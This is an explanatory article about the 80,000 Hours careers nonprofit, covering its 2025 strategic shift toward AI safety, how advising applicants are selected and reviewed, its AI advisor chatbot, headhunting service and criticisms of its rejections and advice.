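# 80,000 Hours career advising and its turn toward AI safety

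## What the service is and why it came to centre on AI

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of working hours in a career, is a British nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do the most good. It publishes a website, a career guide, a podcast and videos, runs a job board, and offers one-on-one advising by video call, all for free. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation in Oxford in 2011. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

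80,000 Hours is still closely tied to the effective altruism (EA) movement. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved in EA, a higher share than for anything else. This is much of the reason the dispute described below was so heated, since people who had never worked for 80,000 Hours felt they had a stake in what it covered.

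Until 2025 the organisation belonged to Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA projects. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run Effective Ventures' UK foundation, and interim leaders served until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours split from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and became two UK entities: a company that runs the programmes and a registered charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Joel Tan, a researcher and grantmaker in global health, wrote in 2024 or earlier that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in EA. He added that all of Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours over the previous two to three years had come from a team concerned with global catastrophic risks.

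Advising is a small part of 80,000 Hours. The organisation's *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports 50 staff, 12 of them in career services, the team that runs advising, the job board and headhunting (sending hiring managers lists of candidates). Four advisors were then aiming for a combined total of roughly 300 calls a quarter. In the same half-year, the team launched a test version of its AI advisor, a career chatbot, under the name AdvisorBot.

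### A gradual turn

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but most of its work was not about AI until much later. It later acknowledged that its investment in the subject had varied by year and by programme. Headhunting concentrated on AI because the team was too small to cover more. The podcast covered a wide range of subjects, and only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main feed in 2024 focused on AI.

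In September 2023, 80,000 Hours' advisors took questions on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, with Abigail Hoskin leading the answers. One person had heard that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety", meaning work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and wanted figures to refute it. Hoskin had none to give. The advisors said they were more likely to point people toward AI safety than away from it, partly because it was among the fields they knew best. But they said they ultimately deferred to the advisee's preferences, since people rarely last in work that does not interest them. For instance, they would tell someone who had burnt out in AI safety about other options. Some advisors had considered the field themselves and decided against it.

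This is the advisors' own description and no data support it, but it could be true even if calls are mostly about AI. The choice of advisees matters more than what an advisor says on a call. In April 2025 Bowerman wrote that 80,000 Hours had "for the last few years" been accepting advisees based on their interest in its top problems, especially AI (80,000 Hours, 2025). If someone applies to talk about AI, an advisor can defer to them completely and the call will still be about AI.

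The change in advising has no clear starting date, but it began before the organisation announced anything. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, wrote on the day of the announcement that the group's organisers had already felt uneasy that term about sending students to 80,000 Hours for general career advice, because they knew how far it leaned toward AI. *Open position*, an 80,000 Hours advert for new advisors with a deadline of 2 June 2026, describes the problems the organisation's advisees want to work on as "largely AI safety", with a smaller proportion in biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

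### The announcement of March 2025

80,000 Hours as a whole followed on 20 March 2025, when it published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the discussion underneath, Bowerman defined it more exactly as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

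80,000 Hours argued that leading AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that few people were working on the risks. It also argued that laws and norms for AGI had yet to settle, so there was still time to influence them. Finally, it said it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well while also covering everything else. It did not give funding as a reason.

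The evidence for the 2030 date included a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. One commenter, David Mathers, objected that the Metaculus question could resolve "yes" on a handful of tests, such as putting together a model car, that fall well short of AGI in any important sense. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said it was there to show how far expectations had moved. Cody Fenwick, also on the staff, said the forecast had been around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022. Three years later it was 2030. That is a fair use of the forecast, but a change of opinion does little to support the date itself. The announcement called the date plausible but "far from guaranteed", and described the new strategy as a bet.

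80,000 Hours also said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, publish no new articles on such topics for the foreseeable future, and put less into building the EA community. It would keep existing pages up. It would judge new work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?", which leaves room for subjects such as biosecurity where AI makes an existing danger worse. It added that it still did not think everyone should work on AI.

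Two weeks later Bowerman posted tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Articles on many problems | New articles on AI safety topics only |
| Podcast | About 40% of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80% of episodes on AI |
| Job board | Roles in many cause areas | Slightly higher bar for non-AI roles, and more automated selection of roles in global health, climate and animal welfare |
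| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |
| Advising | Selection by interest in the top problems, AI especially | Little change, with a somewhat higher bar |

The announcement changed advising less than most of 80,000 Hours' other services. Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, said it still planned to talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants whose main interest was not AI.

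### The case against narrowing

The comment with the most support under the announcement came from a forum user called Rocky, who was convinced that the new direction was valuable but still sad about it. Rocky argued that newer and smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers service that covered many cause areas (the broad problems a career can address) and had thirteen years of refinement, a strong position in search results and the trust of a community. Rocky thought it would have been better to launch the AI work under a separate name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. Rocky also argued that if AGI really is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics to be at their most effective now, whether or not they accept that forecast.

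Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, largely conceded the last point. He wrote that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important and was in scope wherever it bore on a world with rapidly advancing AI. He conceded less on the separate name. The staff had considered a second website and might still build one, he wrote, but they would also have to decide what to do with their existing staff time and site, and that site did not convey the urgency they felt. He later told another commenter that the organisation had no distinct non-AI part to spin off, because the new strategy continued a direction it had followed for many years.

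That last reply is persuasive for advising, because its selection had favoured AI for years. It is less persuasive for the website and podcast, which were broad until 2025. It also doesn't answer Rocky's first point, which 80,000 Hours had not tried to answer in the announcement. The announcement said outright that other areas would now be more neglected.

Jakob Lohmar shared this worry. He argued that some EA organisation should give career advice across cause areas, and that it should be 80,000 Hours because its record and reputation make it the best placed. A user named Jason replied that one could argue the same way for AI, since some organisation should give excellent AI career advice now and 80,000 Hours could do it soonest. Both arguments are reasonable, so the practical question is which of the two gaps another organisation could fill faster. Lohmar thought the history and brand of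 80,000 Hours suited it better to the general role.

Other critics doubted that a central EA organisation should commit to one cause at all. Zach Groff works on AI full-time and is mostly persuaded that the long-run future matters enormously, but he thought the top cause was too uncertain for an organisation that draws people in through a general wish to do good. He also cited survey results in which about 30% of people in EA said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. Arden Koehler, who led the website team at 80,000 Hours, accepted that the audience might shrink, but expected to gain some new listeners, such as older people whom the previous message had not attracted. She argued that careers differ so much in their impact that telling people plainly about AI could do more good even with a smaller readership. Her colleague Chana Messinger, who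 was new to the staff, said the shift "could definitely be a mistake".

A related complaint was that 80,000 Hours now treats the question of what does the most good as settled. Koehler replied to one such critic that people and organisations have always needed some nearer goal to aim at in order to do good. The forum user Larks argued that the organisation had never covered opera or beach cleanups either, and that being neutral between causes means being willing to back any of them on the evidence, rather than backing all of them. This defence holds as long as the organisation would change its mind. It said it would identify signs that the strategy was failing. Commenters asked it to publish them, and one wanted a commitment to return to the broader mission if AI progress fell short of a named benchmark by 2030.

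Geoffrey Miller objected from the other side. He supported more emphasis on AI risk but thought the aim of helping the transition to AGI "go well" assumed that a safe route exists, when the only sensible goal might be to stop AI development. Koehler replied that working out how to pause or slow development fell within the new focus. She was less pessimistic than Miller about the prospects without a halt, but thought a halt was less likely than he did.

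### Whether applicants could tell

For someone deciding whether to book a call, the sharpest dispute dates from 2024 or earlier and concerns how clearly 80,000 Hours discloses its preference for AI work. Tan asked whether an average person in EA who signs up for advising would understand that the organisation would prefer them to prioritise AGI, and thought not. The front page did not mention AGI. The "Start here" page mentioned the priority given to existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, 22 paragraphs down. The advising page referred only to "pressing problems", and only in the questions at the bottom. Tan had given to EA charities for about a decade but did not realise how strongly the organisation favoured AI until taking a job in the field.

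Speaking for 80,000 Hours, Koehler denied that the organisation worked almost exclusively on AI, though she thought AI took up most of the effort in some programmes. She called the organisation cause neutral but "not cause *agnostic*", because it had a view about what mattered most and published it as a ranked list on one of its most popular pages. Jamie Harris, who ran a separate organisation that looks for talent, agreed with her. AI was first on that list, and 80,000 Hours stated quite prominently on its advising page that advisors were most helpful to people interested in the problems it considers most pressing.

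The two sides largely agreed about what was on the website. Harris saw no harm in a casual reader missing the emphasis on AI, provided the reader got something useful. Tan wanted the emphasis stated up front, a view 80,000 Hours had once taken itself. In a forum reply from when it had about 14 staff, it sympathised with people who had felt a "bait and switch" on entering EA, and gave that as one reason for being much more open about its priorities on a central page of the site.

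The March 2025 announcement met Tan's demand, but only for people who read it. Neel Nanda, commenting there, called the announcement a substantial improvement because he thought the organisation should state any strong views about where its advice leads and let people decide. Under Bowerman's April plan, the website would put AI "front-and-centre", but newcomers to the front page would still see a general message about careers with impact, and new users would still start with the broad career guide. This leaves part of Tan's complaint unanswered, since he was worried about those newcomers.

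Openness also doesn't settle how far advisors should steer people toward a cause. Jason said career advice ranges from client-centred counselling to recruiting for a cause, and that advisors, like therapists, can hold firm views while staying open to other conclusions in the conversation. He thought 80,000 Hours had never been at the counselling end and had now moved further from it. The change affected group organisers most directly. Birnbaum expected to stop referring students who had just finished an introductory EA course, many of whom had not yet settled on a cause.

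### Where other careers advice went

Probably Good, a careers organisation that covers many cause areas, was the obvious candidate to take those students. It first opened one-on-one advising in May 2023 (Probably Good, 2023), later paused it, and relaunched it in the same month as the 80,000 Hours announcement. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, Probably Good thanked 80,000 Hours for advice that had been "instrumental" in shaping the programme. On 25 March 2025, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, mentioned the relaunch as recent news while explaining that his own organisation was not the right home for such a service. By 18 November, Probably Good reported in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) that it had roughly doubled its capacity, but it did not give a number of calls.

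Animal Advocacy Careers offers career advising for animal welfare. Its staff reported 100 one-on-one calls in 2024 and a goal of 200 for 2025 in a comment under *Why you should apply for career advising*. 80,000 Hours held 1,317 calls in 2024. Smaller services advise particular groups, including consultants, medical professionals and Christians, and several EA city and national groups also do a good deal of advising. Many of these services and groups have met in a working group with 80,000 Hours since late spring 2025, according to *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*.

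This partly answers the question Lohmar and Jason had reached. Within days, others began to fill the gap 80,000 Hours had left in general career advice, with its help, though Rocky's doubt about scale and reputation still applies. People do not have to choose between the two services. When someone asked Probably Good which to use, it recommended applying to both.

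## Who gets a call

Applying for a call takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, then head of the advising team, told organisers of EA groups in 2025 that the form had only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant finds most pressing, and which careers they are considering. Applicants don't need a finished plan. As of late November 2026, 80,000 Hours' advising page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, asks for no more than a couple of paragraphs on their current thinking. The organisation replies within about two to three weeks. Accepted applicants get a link to book a video call and can choose their advisor.

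80,000 Hours wants applicants who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and already know the basic ideas in its career guide. They should also be able to excel in a challenging career and be interested in the organisation's list of pressing problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". It says it is most helpful to people who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. Applicants can be open to that possibility without ranking AI first, and the organisation encourages people who have not settled on a problem to apply.

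Background reading matters more than the short application form suggests. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* listed material including the organisation's own articles, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and books by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. The organisation said it was "much more likely" to accept people who had explored such things. Some of that is surely selection, since someone who reads Bostrom by choice is already close to the kind of applicant 80,000 Hours is looking for. As a rule of thumb, one item that resonated with the applicant is enough, such as the career guide or an introductory course on effective altruism.

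### The automated first review

An automated system helps with the first review. 80,000 Hours developed the system's criteria from over 6,000 advising calls and over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. When the organisation is highly confident that staff would make the same decision as the system, that decision can stand without human review. Staff look at many applications afterwards, and they periodically check that the system's decisions still match their own. Applicants who doubt the result can email the team to ask for another review.

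The system is judged by how closely it agrees with staff, and staff get some applications wrong. In the 2023 question session that Hoskin led, the advisors said that reviewing is hard and that they knew of rejected applicants who went on to do well in the field. A system that closely copies their judgement will copy those mistakes too. 80,000 Hours does not say on the page what share of decisions the system makes alone, or how often a re-review changes the outcome. Asking for a re-review takes one email, so a borderline applicant has little to lose by trying.

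80,000 Hours was slow to describe how it reviews applications consistently. In November 2025, *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* said that an "AI system" might decide some applications without a human, but the same page still told rejected applicants "We read every application individually". The team had written that sentence in about 2021 to soften the page's message to people it turned down. It did so in the comments under an EA Forum post by Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson about plans for the one-on-one team. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had removed the sentence and changed "AI system" to "automated system".

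### A growing preference for experience

Other parts of the page changed more over that year. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* listed chatting with the AI advisor as the first step and applying for a call as the second. The September version, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, also put the AI advisor first. The November version leads with the call again, but for a different audience.

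| Version of the page | Offered first | Usual reply time | Experience sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Call with an advisor | About two weeks | Any career stage |
| July 2026 | AI advisor | Within two weeks | Any career stage |
| September 2026 | AI advisor | About two weeks | Any career stage |
| November 2026 | Call with an advisor | Two to three weeks | Often at least five years |

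In the newest version, 80,000 Hours says it is focusing on people who can make a big difference soon, in their current job or a new one. This often means "at least 5 years of work experience, but not always". The organization tells established professionals that they need no background in AI and can come with a single question. It also says that employers working on AI risk often find experienced people the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management.

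The strategy 80,000 Hours (2026) published in May helps explain the change. The organisation aims broadly at people aged 18 to 45, and its career services try to cover the whole range. It thinks younger people are more willing to change careers, while older people can often contribute sooner. Contributing sooner matters more if advanced AI may arrive within a few years. In about 2021, the team had wanted more calls with people who were just discovering effective altruism.

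Students can still apply. The November FAQ repeats the previous year's welcome to students word for word and offers help with choosing subjects or finding something useful to do in the vacations. The line about five years is newer, though, so it is probably the better guide to a student's chances. However, the November version may be a landing page for mid-career professionals, with a more general page still in use elsewhere.

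### Applicants with other priorities

In 2025, group organisers asked Porteous whether to keep sending people to 80,000 Hours after its March announcement. He thought the team still had useful advice on its other top problems, but he didn't say how much higher the bar would be for people not mainly interested in AI.

Porteous thought the two questions on the form were worth answering even if no call followed. He thought the ten minutes were worthwhile for someone interested in a listed problem and not too worried about rejection. He acknowledged that rejection had downsides. 80,000 Hours had turned him down when he was running his own university group, and some later rejections had made him lose momentum in his job search.

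Another forum user more bluntly advised recommending 80,000 Hours only to people who lean heavily toward AI or might suit it, and warning them that they will hear only about AI careers. The warning goes further than Porteous's answer supports, since someone set on animal welfare can still get a call. But the advice seems sensible as a rough guide to who is likely to be accepted.

### Applications and calls

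80,000 Hours published the following totals in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The last column divides calls by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications grew more than tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold and fell in the final year. The organisation named staffing as the main limit on growth, and in 2023 its advisors estimated a full-time workload at about 400 calls a year.

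The last column only approximates an acceptance rate. Repeat calls and any calls that come from outreach raise the figure, while people who are accepted but never book lower it. Someone who applies in December may talk to an advisor in January, and someone who applies twice counts as two applications. These effects couldn't plausibly explain a fall from 38 to 14, so getting a call clearly became much harder.

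The figures for 2025 and 2026 are plans rather than counts. In its 2025 review, the organisation expected to hold about 1,400 calls that year, which is difficult to reconcile with its report that a higher bar had cut calls by about 20%. Its target of roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026 would come to about 1,200 over a full year. The advising page is not a reliable guide to the number of calls either, because its figure rose from "over 5,000 people" in September 2026 to "over 8,000" in November, far too large an increase for two months of calls.

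### Outreach and referrals

80,000 Hours approaches some people to offer them a call. It had tried this before 2021, when Niel and Michelle reported that talking to people who applied through the website seemed more effective, though they were fairly uncertain. One reason was that the application form told advisors a good deal about a person before they spoke. About a year later, *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space* (Hutchinson, 2022) explained that the team planned to try again. By 2025 it was offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Its 2026 advert for new advisors offered them the chance to take charge of setting the standard for getting a call and of finding advisees through active outreach, partnerships, targeted advertising and events.

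In 2024 the team also offered career grants to encourage referrals. Anyone could create a personal link to the application form and share it. If advisors spoke to two people who had applied through the link by 6 October, the referrer had a good chance of winning $5,000 for things like tuition, conference travel or paid coaching.

One critic on the EA Forum said the scheme recalled the movement's excesses before FTX collapsed, and doubted that people who had passed up a free service would gain much from it. The staff member running the scheme replied that only about a third of attendees at EA conferences had ever applied, and that calls made the most difference to people who were modestly involved. The staff member added that hiring managers sometimes say their best candidate is 25% better than the next. In a job paying $100,000, the staff member calculated, that difference is worth $25,000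 a year, half of the $50,000 the scheme would cost.

This assumes that a call puts a better candidate into a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and the staff member accepted that advising deserved only part of the credit. Uptake was also poor. At the time of the exchange, the scheme was close to its worst case, which was ten referrers with two calls each, or $2,500 a call in grants. The staff member estimated that this was at most about seven times the average cost of a call.

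### The complaint about rejections

80,000 Hours invites many more people to apply than it can talk to. Niel and Michelle named this as one of their biggest worries about expanding, and a commenter on their post argued that the advising did slightly more harm than good. The commenter wrote that rejection was extremely upsetting and hard not to read as "you are not good enough", particularly for people who had found 80,000 Hours while unhappy in their job or studies. Applicants could wait a month for an answer. The commenter also argued that 80,000 Hours, as the best-known service, discouraged others from starting one, yet chose people who needed little help. The commenter suggested a lottery, a small charitable donation as a filter, or a few expert advisors managing a pool of volunteers.

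In a reply apparently written by Hutchinson, the team accepted much of this. It said that turning people down was the worst part of the job, and that it had spent much of the previous year looking for an equally effective model that rejected fewer people, without finding one. It agreed that a month was too long to wait and said the wait had already fallen to a week or two. But it disputed the point about need. It said the people 80,000 Hours could help most were those who lacked guidance and introductions, so choosing people by how much it could help them should favour that group, although it was not always good at identifying them.

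Hutchinson wrote in 2022 that she had heard people say they should stay out of careers work because "80k has it covered". She told them this was wrong and that she would welcome even direct copies of her own service. Omer Nevo, a founder of Probably Good, replied that his team had shared the worry before it started and had then found 80,000 Hours very supportive. This exchange is good evidence of how 80,000 Hours treats newcomers, but weaker evidence of how many people its size puts off, because those people never start anything.

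The complaint came up again in the 2023 question session, where one person called the contrast between the constant invitations and the many rejections "pretty cutting". The advisors answered that inviting more people to apply brought in more of those they could help. They said a rejection was not a judgment of someone's potential, since a first-year student, for example, might get more from the career guide. People could apply again after six months. Alex Lawsen, who had recently left after managing the advisors, said rejection was the most common reason given by people who told 80,000 Hours that its advising had harmed them. He said the numbers were very low, but that there could be more cases among people who don't respond to surveys.

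The problem has grown since the first complaint. Applications exceeded calls by about 1,400 in 2021 and by about 8,100 in 2024. When 80,000 Hours turns someone down, it often suggests another person to talk to or something to read, but until recently it had no personal advice of its own to offer in place of a call.

### The AI advisor

80,000 Hours now has a chatbot, which began in late 2025 as a test tool to help advisees prepare for calls. By July 2026 it was open to anyone with a free account. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. It runs on Claude Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The team has not trained the model further, but gives it instructions and context. The model's original training already covered much of what 80,000 Hours has published, and the team instructs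 it to search for the material when details or recent changes matter.

The team has built a job board search, a career quiz, a memory of what each user has said, and emails that can remind people of deadlines around the model. Users can upload a CV and opt in to the organisation's headhunting database. The developers have also tried to stop the chatbot from flattering people. They test that it doesn't offer empty encouragement when a user rightly suspects that a job is out of reach for now.

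The chatbot is open to people with other priorities. JP Addison, who wrote the post, says that someone who asks for help finding a job in animal welfare will get it, while someone who asks which cause to prioritise will hear about AI safety. This makes the chatbot more useful to some of the people the calls now tend to exclude. One user whom 80,000 Hours had rejected for a call was glad to get its approach to careers through the chatbot.

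In 2023 the advisors argued against building an AI advisor. They told Hoskin's question session that bad or invented advice could damage the organisation's reputation, and that there was little to gain when anyone could ask ChatGPT to play an 80,000 Hours advisor. They also lacked the staff for such a large project. One of them, Sudhanshu Kasewa, was nevertheless keen on the idea.

Better models and more staff have weakened the earlier objections but not eliminated them. Addison and colleagues concede that access to a leading model is a large part of what they offer and that claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, is hard to beat. Addison has seen the AI advisor give poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. 80,000 Hours labels the advisor experimental and warns that administrators may review conversations.

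The chatbot might eventually help decide who talks to a human advisor. A commenter on *AI uplift for careers* suggested using the information the chatbot gathers about people to allocate advisors' time, since a short application reveals so little. Someone replied that this was basically right, "though there are complications".

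## The call and the referrals that follow

Before the call, 80,000 Hours asks the advisee to fill in a preparation document, which takes about an hour. It has questions about what the advisee means by positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. In a post written for applicants around 2023, 80,000 Hours said that advisees consistently named the document as one of the most valuable parts of advising. Anyone can make a copy, and the advisors have encouraged people they turn down to fill it in and show their answers to someone they trust.

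Calls last about half an hour and almost always take place on Zoom. With people early in their careers, the advisor usually begins with their current situation and the path they would follow by default. The two then set the person's skills aside and discuss what the world needs, including which problems to work on and how a career could fit the person's values. They then return to skills and interests, and ask which of those problems the person could make progress on. They also discuss long-term options, ways to test them, and any upcoming decision. By the end, the advisee should have a list of things to do in the next week, month, six months and year.

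Advisors often find that people haven't thought about their basic aims. In the question session that Hoskin led in 2023, one advisor described asking people why they wanted a particular job and then why that reason mattered to them. They very often had no clear answer.

People who have already settled on a cause get different questions, such as how they expect their work to lead to the result they want (their "theory of change"). For established professionals, the call is now closer to a consultation. 80,000 Hours offers to tell them which roles are hard to fill and to test their reasoning about leaving a job or starting an organisation. It also promises to tell them if they could do more good by staying where they are.

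Advisors can't hire anyone, and they don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or practise interviews. In its post for applicants, 80,000 Hours explained that many other services offer this help, and that it would rather help people improve the world than compete with each other for jobs. It does publish written advice on applying, including *How to become a better applicant in one week*.

In 2023, advisees could write to their advisor whenever a big decision came up. According to the current advising page, advisors stay in touch only "in some cases". 80,000 Hours often speaks to people just once. It is most open to a second call when an advisee's situation has changed, such as when they have switched to a different problem, narrowed their options to a final few, or nearly finished a degree.

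### The advisors and their workload

One advisor estimated in 2023 that each advisee took 2.25 hours, including preparation, the call, notes and research afterwards, introductions and follow-up emails. At about 400 calls a year, that comes to 900 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. Advisors spent the rest of their time keeping up with the field and its job market and doing other tasks, such as marketing and measuring impact.

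In its 2026 advert for new advisors, 80,000 Hours expects each advisor to hold 10 to 12 calls a week, or 450 to 540 over 45 working weeks. The team's target for early 2026 works out at just under six calls a week for each of its four advisors. Either the workload is rising sharply or the advert describes a full week rather than an average one.

Five advisors now take calls. Laura González Salmerón, who manages the team, was an equity analyst for three years. Sudhanshu Kasewa has been a consultant and a research engineer at a start-up. Carrick Flynn trained as a lawyer and has worked in human rights, public health, biosecurity and politics. Emily Dardaman researched risks from advanced AI at the think tank of the consultancy BCG and later spent two years advising management consultants who wanted more impactful work. Jack Rafferty founded and ran LEEP, a charity that prevents lead poisoning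 in children.

The team was different when a commenter complained, under the post for applicants, that none of the advisors seemed to have much professional experience. The commenter thought that some knowledge only comes with a longer career. Hoskin agreed that life experience was valuable, giving the example of being a mother of two, and asked for the names of experienced people who might make good advisors.

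Her reply didn't really address the complaint, but hiring since then has partly done so. Of the five advisors in 2023, only Kasewa is still listed. In its 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours asks for a track record in a field such as research, policy, operations or entrepreneurship, and treats coaching experience as optional. It also expects advisors to know two or three subjects well enough to push back on senior people who work in them. That knowledge matters more now that 80,000 Hours often looks for advisees with at least five years of experience.

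### Introductions

Introductions are among the main things advisors can offer after a call. On its advising page, 80,000 Hours says it made over 1,500 of them "last year", to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. If that means 2025, it made roughly one introduction for every call it had expected to hold, though some advisees surely got several and others none. The figure doesn't show how many introductions led to a job, a grant or even a useful conversation.

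Some introductions have an obvious purpose, such as connecting a hiring manager with someone who fits a vacancy. Hutchinson's *How to have high impact conversations* describes several less obvious ones. Someone working in a field can explain what the job is like day to day, how they got it, and things that are hard to find out from outside. Meeting them can also make the career seem more attainable. One former advisee commented that even general accounts of people's careers had been surprisingly helpful, because they showed who was entering a field and how.

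The team calls these contacts "specialists". It finds them at conferences, through referrals, among people who once applied for advising, and by approaching people whose work it admires. It encourages specialists to begin with open-ended questions, be clear about the limits of their expertise, and mention when others in the field would disagree with them. It also asks them to treat the conversation as professional. When Hutchinson answered questions about the system, the team was short of cybersecurity specialists and wanted more advisees with enough experience to join government agencies.

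### Courses, fellowships and grants

Advisors also point people to training, and 80,000 Hours has published two lists of the resources they most commonly recommend. One of these, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), includes a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches newcomers about AI safety, and the curriculum of ARENA, a programme in the engineering skills the research requires. It also includes fellowships that offer mentoring and often funding, such as MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, SPAR, Pivotal and one run by Anthropic.

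For governance, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* recommends another BlueDot course and a range of fellowships, which require very different commitments.

| Governance fellowship | Commitment and location |
|---|---|
| SPAR and Future Impact Group | Part-time, worldwide |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Full-time over the summer, in Washington DC or remote |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Full-time for three months, with US and UK streams |
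| MATS and Astra policy streams | Full-time for three months or more |
| RAND CAST | Full-time for a year or more, in the US or UK |
| Horizon and TechCongress | Full-time for a year or more, in Washington DC |
| Talos Network | Full-time, in Europe |

Someone with a job and a family could try the part-time programmes without resigning. Most of the others require leaving work for at least a few months, and several require living in a particular city or region.

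After the call, advisees also get an invitation to an alumni Slack group, where they can meet each other and hear about opportunities. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours had also made some small grants to advisees to remove obstacles to a career move, and it wanted a new advisor to assess these grants and work out a clearer strategy for them. They are separate from the career grants it offered for referrals in 2024.

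### Headhunting

Advisees can also agree to let 80,000 Hours recommend them for jobs through its headhunting service, which is separate from advising and serves employers. The service concentrates on organisations that work on advanced AI, including some in biosecurity, so opting in is likely to be less useful to advisees with other interests.

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a 2026 job advert, describes how a search works. The headhunter usually talks to the hiring manager about the role for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's comments on a first list. The headhunter then uses an AI model to draw up a rubric for judging candidates, and the system searches a database of more than 16,000 people. The headhunter reviews the top 100 to 300, removes the weaker matches, adds others who seem suitable and sends the list to the hiring manager, who can invite those people to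 apply or to suggest someone else.

A search now takes a headhunter two to five hours, even though 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that automation had cut that time to as little as five minutes. It was unsure then how well the automated lists compared with those made by people, which may be why so much of the human work has returned.

80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021, when early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising. It restarted the service in 2023 because it knew more candidates, there were more jobs in AI safety, and it now put more value on work that produces results soon. Headhunters ran 129 searches in all of 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 they ran 187, for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted the suggested candidates more than 2,000 times. Lucia De Santis wrote for 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that the service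 had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advert from 2026, estimates that the list includes the eventual hire in about one in six searches. It also estimates that roughly half of eventual hires were never in the database, rising to closer to two-thirds for the highest-priority searches. These estimates imply that about a third of eventual hires were in the database but not on the list. 80,000 Hours says it can overlook such people because it knows too little about their experience or interests.

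A person on the list who was hired might have applied anyway. For 15 placements in the first half of 2025, 80,000 Hours used a stricter test, which required that the employer had not otherwise been considering the person and that the person had not applied by another route. By mid-2025, it knew of 24 placements since 2023, out of 491 searches, in which its search had made some difference.

None of these figures measures advising, because people can join the database without having a call and the 40 placements include everyone the headhunters helped. But advising and headhunting do share information, and 80,000 Hours wants to collect more candidate data through advising and its other products. The advert says 80,000 Hours should be able to explain where each piece of information came from and what permission it has to use it. An advisee who plans to speak frankly about a current employer could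 reasonably ask what will go into the database.

### The risk of bad advice

One person in the 2023 question session worried that advisors, who often had only a few pages of writing and a single call to go on, might push someone toward work that didn't suit them. The advisee might then keep quiet, because the same advisor could be recommending them to employers. The questioner's own call had gone well, but they had heard of a handful of bad experiences second- or third-hand.

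Lawsen, the advisors' former manager, replied that they often had even less than a few pages. But he said they mostly suggested next steps, reading or ways to test an idea, rather than a ten-year career path. In his experience, advisors spent far more time easing the pressure on people than adding to it.

Lawsen also described the checks in place. Advisors recorded the great majority of calls, with permission, and shared many of them with colleagues for feedback. He had given substantial feedback on more than 100 calls, including trial calls by people applying to be advisors. Advisees could fill in a form straight after the call and answer later surveys, with the option of anonymity in the surveys. The form did not offer this option because its timing could identify the advisee.

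Lawsen had twice spent five to ten hours investigating concerns about current or former advisors. Both times he was satisfied that there was no continuing risk. He had also helped prevent harm by people advisors introduced advisees to, sometimes by stopping the introductions.

These checks are serious, but they catch false or insensitive remarks better than poor career suggestions. A colleague listening to a recording can tell that an advisor sounded too confident. But it may take months to become clear whether a job suits someone, and by then 80,000 Hours depends on that person answering a survey to find out.

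An advisor in the same session gave the example of having underestimated how hard it was to get a technical AI safety job and having been too optimistic about acceptance rates at different organisations. Another advisor pointed out the mistake, and the first felt bad about it and had since corrected it, but presumably some advisees had already heard the advice.

Competition was severe. Another participant had applied to more than five fellowships that each had 500% to 3,000% more applicants than places. The advisors agreed that the shortage of mentors and jobs was frustrating. They recommended a PhD or a period in the software industry as a way into technical work, and said that governance had more openings. They also argued that machine learning skills would still be useful to people who never got a safety job. This advice is reasonable for someone who is able to spend a few years preparing,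 but it offers little comfort to someone who has already left a job expecting to move quickly.

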